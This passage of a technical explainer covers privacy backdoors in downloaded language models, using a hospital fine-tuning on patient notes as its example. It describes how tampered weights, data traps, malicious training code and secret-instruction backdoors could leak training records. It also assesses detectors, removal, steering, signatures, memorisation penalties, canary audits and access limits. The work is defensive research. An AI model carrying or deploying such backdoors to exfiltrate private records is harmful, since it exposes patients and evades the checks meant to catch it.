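The experimenters could settle the matter by repeating the private fine-tuning without the emails that contain the three addresses, then measuring the exposure again. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test, but the definition of DP implies that if the addresses pass the threshold almost every time when they are in the data, they also pass it at least 78% of the time when they aren't. Either the warm-up and the surrounding text account for most of the exposure, or the training wasn't private at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The paper's comparison with a benign starting model can't show which explanation is right, because that model had no warm-up on the masked emails.

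### When the supplier's code runs during training

The guarantee covers malicious weights but not malicious code. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that the privacy accountant's figure is valid only if the software matches the accountant's assumptions, and that wrongly set noise and faulty sampling have both invalidated it in practice. Those were mistakes, but a supplier whose code runs at every training step could break the assumptions deliberately.

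This is an analysis, not an experimental result. DP-SGD requires each gradient to depend only on one record and the current weights. Suppose the supplier's code stores Mr Hall's note and mixes it into the computation for other records in later batches, so that their gradients also carry information about him. The training program still clips every gradient to length $C$ and adds the usual noise, but the privacy accounting wrongly assumes that his note can affect only the steps in which the program picked it.

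In Feng and Tramèr's run at $\varepsilon = 3$, the note was used in about 27 of the 2,700 steps. If the code brought the note into one other record's gradient at every step, its influence could add up to $2{,}700C$, against the same noise of $52C$. The bell curves with and without the note would then be about 52 standard deviations apart instead of half of one, and an attacker could tell them apart almost without error. The privacy accountant would still compute $\varepsilon = 3$. The code could also copy data into parts of the model that the training program doesn't update, which receive no noise.

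The test in which DP-SGD stopped the theft of keys doesn't rule this out, because it covered only one piece of code and one private training program. A supplier who expected DP-SGD could write the code differently.

An audit might expose the problem. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a method that detects privacy violations caused by errors in DP-SGD software. In its main test at $\varepsilon = 8$, adding 5,000 canaries to the training data lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the canaries would have to resemble the data the code targets. Code that reacts only to phone numbers would handle an artificial image or a random sentence correctly, so the audit would find nothing wrong. The hospital is safer running the tampered weights with a library's official model code and a trusted DP program, because the proof then applies again.

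## Detecting tampered models and limiting what they can leak

Most backdoor detectors look for a trigger that makes a model produce a wrong or harmful output. This works for integrity backdoors, but a privacy backdoor may have no trigger, and before fine-tuning it has no private data to reveal. A model prepared with PreCurious differs from an untampered one mainly in predicting clinical text better. A data trap responds to certain inputs but holds no record before fine-tuning. The backdoor that makes chat models repeat their fine-tuning queries does have a trigger, the secret instruction, but until the victim trains the model, it produces only a harmless question from the supplier's own collection.

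Detectors are unreliable even on the backdoors they target. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, on which some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor itself. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a backdoor's trigger from a model's internal activity, already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in February 2026, but it too is for backdoors with triggers, so it probably would not detect PreCurious.

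### Probing the model's behaviour

One test for backdoors takes little compute and needs only text access to the model. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed each reply back to the model as the next prompt. They expect the text to drift towards whatever the model was last trained on, including any backdoor.

They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters so that requests such as one for login details produced the name of a type of attack. They then started chains of up to ten steps on each model from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke. The chains reached a backdoor in 23 of the 120 model-prompt combinations (19.2%) and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times reached a backdoor in only one combination.

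For Llama-3.2, one chain set off the alarm on the tampered version and two did on the clean version, so a hospital testing both would have suspected the wrong one. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but that cut-off comes from the same data and needs testing on new data.

The test was also easy because backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data and the triggers were everyday requests that could come up in a conversation. A model talking to itself is much less likely to produce a trigger that is a random string.

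Hasan and Hossain didn't test a privacy backdoor. If a chain reached the chat model's secret instruction, the output would be an ordinary question, and a check for malicious words would not flag it. The loop may be more useful after fine-tuning, when the hospital can compare the output with its own notes. A match would show a leak, though an untampered model could leak the same way.

Hasan and Hossain also describe BAIT, an earlier detector that reconstructs the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. On 153 models, it separated backdoored from clean ones with an AUC of 0.98. A privacy backdoor usually has no fixed output to reconstruct, because what it leaks depends on the victim's data. However, the supplier of a tampered chat model may add a made-up reply to recognise services built on it. A search for fixed outputs might find that reply and expose the tampering.

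### Inspecting weights and activations

A hospital that has the model file can inspect the model for tampering. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for Lazarus, their method of planting commands in dormant neurons. The detectors flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones without an original model for comparison.

That false-alarm rate is too high for scanning a public hub. If one model in a thousand has such an edit, then among 100,000 models the detectors would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 9,700. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The detectors are more useful to a hospital that has already narrowed its choice to two or three models and can examine each alarm.

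Other methods compare the suspect model with a clean one:

- *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model to monitor it in use. The method stopped up to 100% of triggered attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. This helped auditors find behaviours that experimenters had hidden in test models, including backdoors.
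- *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, which summarises a 2026 preprint, proposes training a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on harmless text. Whatever the clean model fails to reproduce is likely to belong to the hidden behaviour.

These studies concern triggered backdoors and other hidden behaviours, not leaks of fine-tuning data. Imitation would probably miss PreCurious, because the tampering changes how the model handles ordinary text, and the clean model would learn that change too. Comparing weights would show that somebody had trained the model further, but it would show the same for every legitimate medical fine-tune. The monitoring method is more likely to work against the chat-model backdoor, because the attacker has to send the secret instruction to steal anything.

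Data traps are easier to look for, and their design suggests a check that doesn't need a clean model. The hospital could run some of its notes through the downloaded model without training it, so that the traps store nothing. If the model had 64 traps and each responded to one record in a thousand, about 62 of 1,000 notes would activate at least one trap. The amplified signal should then appear as an extreme value just before the output layer. This check is inferred from Feng and Tramèr's design and hasn't been tested, and large transformers produce some extreme values even without traps.

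*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes a different kind of data theft, in which an altered architecture passes one user's input to another user when a service processes their requests together. It proposes a check that traces how information can flow through the model and formally proves whether the requests stay separate. The check found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that mixed requests unintentionally. But it doesn't cover fine-tuning, which is supposed to let information flow from the training records into the weights.

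### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is this uncertain, the hospital might prefer to treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to clean it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a second, dummy backdoor. The defender chooses a trigger, trains the model to misbehave when given it, then trains the model to behave properly when given the same trigger. The paper found that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, even if their triggers look nothing alike. Removing the dummy backdoor therefore tends to disable the unknown one too.

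The main tests used backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unknown triggers worked on 78% to 93% of requests before the treatment and on 1% to 7% afterwards. Ordinary training on refusals left success rates between 24% and 88%. The treatment didn't reduce Llama's helpfulness score, but Mistral-7B's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the hidden backdoor causes. Training out a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user didn't reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The main experiments didn't include a privacy backdoor. The method might work on the chat-model backdoor, because a defender could train the model to repeat queries when given a dummy instruction and then train that behaviour out, but PreCurious has no trigger for a dummy to imitate.

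Steering is less invasive because it leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents (models with a hidden harmful behaviour) worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the model, and multiple-choice tests could miss the damage to its written answers.

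Their summary doesn't mention privacy backdoors, and steering would be a poor remedy for them. Steering might stop a service from outputting a patient note, but the note would still be in the weights for anyone who obtained the model file.

Further training on harmless data could work against data traps, because each trap closes after capturing one record. The hospital could fine-tune the model on similar public notes before using its own. If each trap responds to one record in a thousand and the batch size is 64, all but about 0.2% of the traps would have captured a public note after 100 batches, and the attacker would recover only public text from them. This too follows from the design and seems to be untested. It would not stop PreCurious and might even help the attacker, because PreCurious prepares a model by training it on similar notes.

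A defence that works against one attack may not work against another. Li and colleagues tested defences made for one phase of a model's life (before, during or after fine-tuning) against attacks from another phase, and found that they rarely worked.

### What tampering costs

Tampering has become cheap enough that an attacker can publish many models and wait for someone to download them. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in five models that process both images and text, the largest with 4.3 billion parameters. Each backdoor cost less than $30 in agent fees, not counting the graphics card. All were integrity backdoors, affecting either content moderation or the reading of text in images.

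The study doesn't show that an agent could build a privacy backdoor, though some, such as PreCurious and data traps in small networks, were already easy to build. Data traps in transformers took far more expert work, and how much of that work an agent could now do is an open question.

### What a signature proves

The hospital also has to decide whose model to trust. A supplier can sign the model file's checksum with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A provenance record adds signed statements about the model's history, such as which base model and data the supplier used.

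A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it. This would help a hospital that mistyped a model's name, provided somebody noticed that the signer was not the expected supplier. If an intruder altered the weights before the supplier signed them, the signature would still be valid.

A signature would also be valid if the supplier were the attacker. A PreCurious model could carry a valid signature and an accurate record stating that its maker had fine-tuned GPT-2 on business emails. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes a similar attack on steering, where people share ready-made directions and the texts used to compute them. By replacing 4% to 6% of the tokens in those texts, an attacker can produce a direction that disables a model's refusals. The attacker can then publish the texts and the direction with a certificate that users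 can verify.

Provenance is weakest for the modified versions that people often download. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and all differ from the original weights, so a user can't easily tell whether the uploader changed anything else. A hospital that only needs a smaller model can avoid this problem by compressing the developer's signed release itself.

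Signatures do make suppliers accountable. If someone later discovers a backdoor, everyone who used the signed file can find out they are affected, and the supplier can't easily deny having released it.

### Keeping private details out of the weights

Since the hospital can't be sure that a model is clean, it also needs to limit what a tampered one could leak. Each of these measures interrupts a different step of an attack:

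| Measure | Step it interrupts | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Removing secrets before training | Private details reach the model | Details the removal missed, diagnoses, and who was in the data |
| Gentler training | The model memorises individual records | Records stored by data traps or malicious code |
| Canary audit | None, but it can reveal a leak before the service opens | Data that only the attacker knows how to extract |
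| Withholding the weights | The attacker reads the file | Anything obtainable through queries |
| Withholding loss values | The attacker scores candidate records | Anything the model writes out as text |
| Rate limits | The attacker collects many replies | Secrets that take few queries |
| Output filters | Stolen text leaves the service | Disguised or reworded text |

Removing secrets is the most dependable of these, because no backdoor can leak a phone number that the model never processed. The malicious code described earlier found 98.9% of the contact details and credentials in a set of emails, and a hospital could use similar pattern matching to delete such details from its notes. False matches would matter less to the hospital than to the thief, since deleting a few harmless numbers does little harm. But if 10,000 notes contained 50,000 such details, a program with the same success rate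 would still miss 550. The hospital also couldn't remove the diagnoses without making the notes useless for training.

For what remains, the hospital can reduce how much the model memorises. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied what drives memorisation in fine-tuning. They divided each dataset into two halves, trained one model on each, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to sensitive details. For token $x_t$, the difference is

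$$\mathrm{TRA}_t = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model that trained on the record and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the other one. If the first model gives the next digit of Mr Hall's phone number a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.1, the difference is about 1.8. For a word that both find easy, it is close to zero.

The data included student essays, invented job applications, and medical cases with made-up patient identifiers. Memorisation was greater with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and less predictable details. It also kept growing after the validation loss stopped improving, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs.

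Stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore helps, but it protects rare records least. In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 examples with random four-digit numbers among 2,000 ordinary ones. The model memorised the numbers more strongly than when it trained on those 20 alone, because the ordinary examples kept the validation loss falling for several more epochs, which gave the model more time to memorise them. A hospital's few notes on a rare disease could be exposed in the same way while the validation loss was still falling.

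These models started from untampered weights. The stopping rule matters even more with a tampered model, because the attacker in PreCurious chooses the tampering to suit that rule. A hospital could limit both versions of that attack by setting a low maximum number of epochs and ending training sooner if the validation loss stops falling.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also propose a defence. They add a penalty to the training loss for every token whose difference is above a threshold $\tau$:

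$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w \max(0,\ \mathrm{TRA}_t - \tau),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hospital doesn't have to mark which details are sensitive. On the 20 hidden numbers, the penalty brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with almost no loss of quality. Weight decay, dropout and most other standard precautions barely helped, and differential privacy gave up most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

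The penalty might also weaken PreCurious, because it should still fall on what each record adds if both models start from the same tampered weights. It would probably do little against a data trap, which stores its record in a single step. Unlike differential privacy, the penalty comes with no guarantee. The second model has also trained on real notes, so the hospital would have to guard or delete it.

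Leaving queries out of the loss, refusing the supplier's code and deduplication also help, each against one of the attacks described earlier.

### Auditing with canaries

Before opening the service, the hospital can check for leaks by adding invented patients to the training data and trying to extract their details from the fine-tuned model. For comparison, it should run the same test on a model fine-tuned from a trusted pretrained model.

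A leaked canary is good evidence of a problem, but finding no leaks is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. If none of 20 canaries leaks, the true leak rate for similar records could still be about 14%. With around 300 canaries and no leaks, that figure falls to 1%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues advise testing the sensitive details directly with more than one measure, and comparing the results with those for details the model didn't train on.

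Some backdoors would pass even a large audit. The 64 traps in Feng and Tramèr's first experiment would keep about 56 of 10,000 records, so the chance that they captured at least one of 20 canaries is about 11%. Even if they did, the hospital would have to know which weights to read to find it. An audit of a tampered chat model has a similar weakness, because the hospital doesn't know the secret instruction.

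### Limiting access to the finished model

Keeping the weights private is the best protection against data traps in transformers, because nobody has read these traps through an ordinary text service. It is also worth doing for an untampered model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, on the first few tokens of random text, can reveal what the fine-tuning data was about. If the hospital published a model trained on notes from its HIV clinic, an outsider might learn the subject without extracting any notes.

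Restricting an API to text output blocks attacks that need the loss, such as PreCurious, but not those in which the model writes out the secret. An attacker can also estimate the probability of a short reply by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often that reply appears, though this takes many queries.

Rate limits slow such attacks, but how much they help depends on the attack. With a limit of 100 requests a day, collecting the 15,000 replies that revealed two fifths of one chat model's queries would take 150 days, and the largest version of that attack would take more than 16 years. Stealing keys through malicious code needs only about 880 queries, which would take nine days. Checking whether one patient's note was in the data may take a single query. An attacker with 50 accounts could collect the 15,000 replies in three days, so the hospital should verify its users' identities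 and look for similar requests across accounts.

An output filter is the last chance to stop a leak. The hospital's filter has an advantage over a general safety filter because the hospital knows exactly which text is private and can block any reply that repeats a long passage from its notes. Phone numbers are too short for that rule and need a separate list. The filter can't detect a secret that the model has encoded or reworded, and blocking a reply can also reveal information. If an attacker gets the model to repeat a sentence from a patient's letter and the service blocks the reply, that suggests the letter was in the training data.
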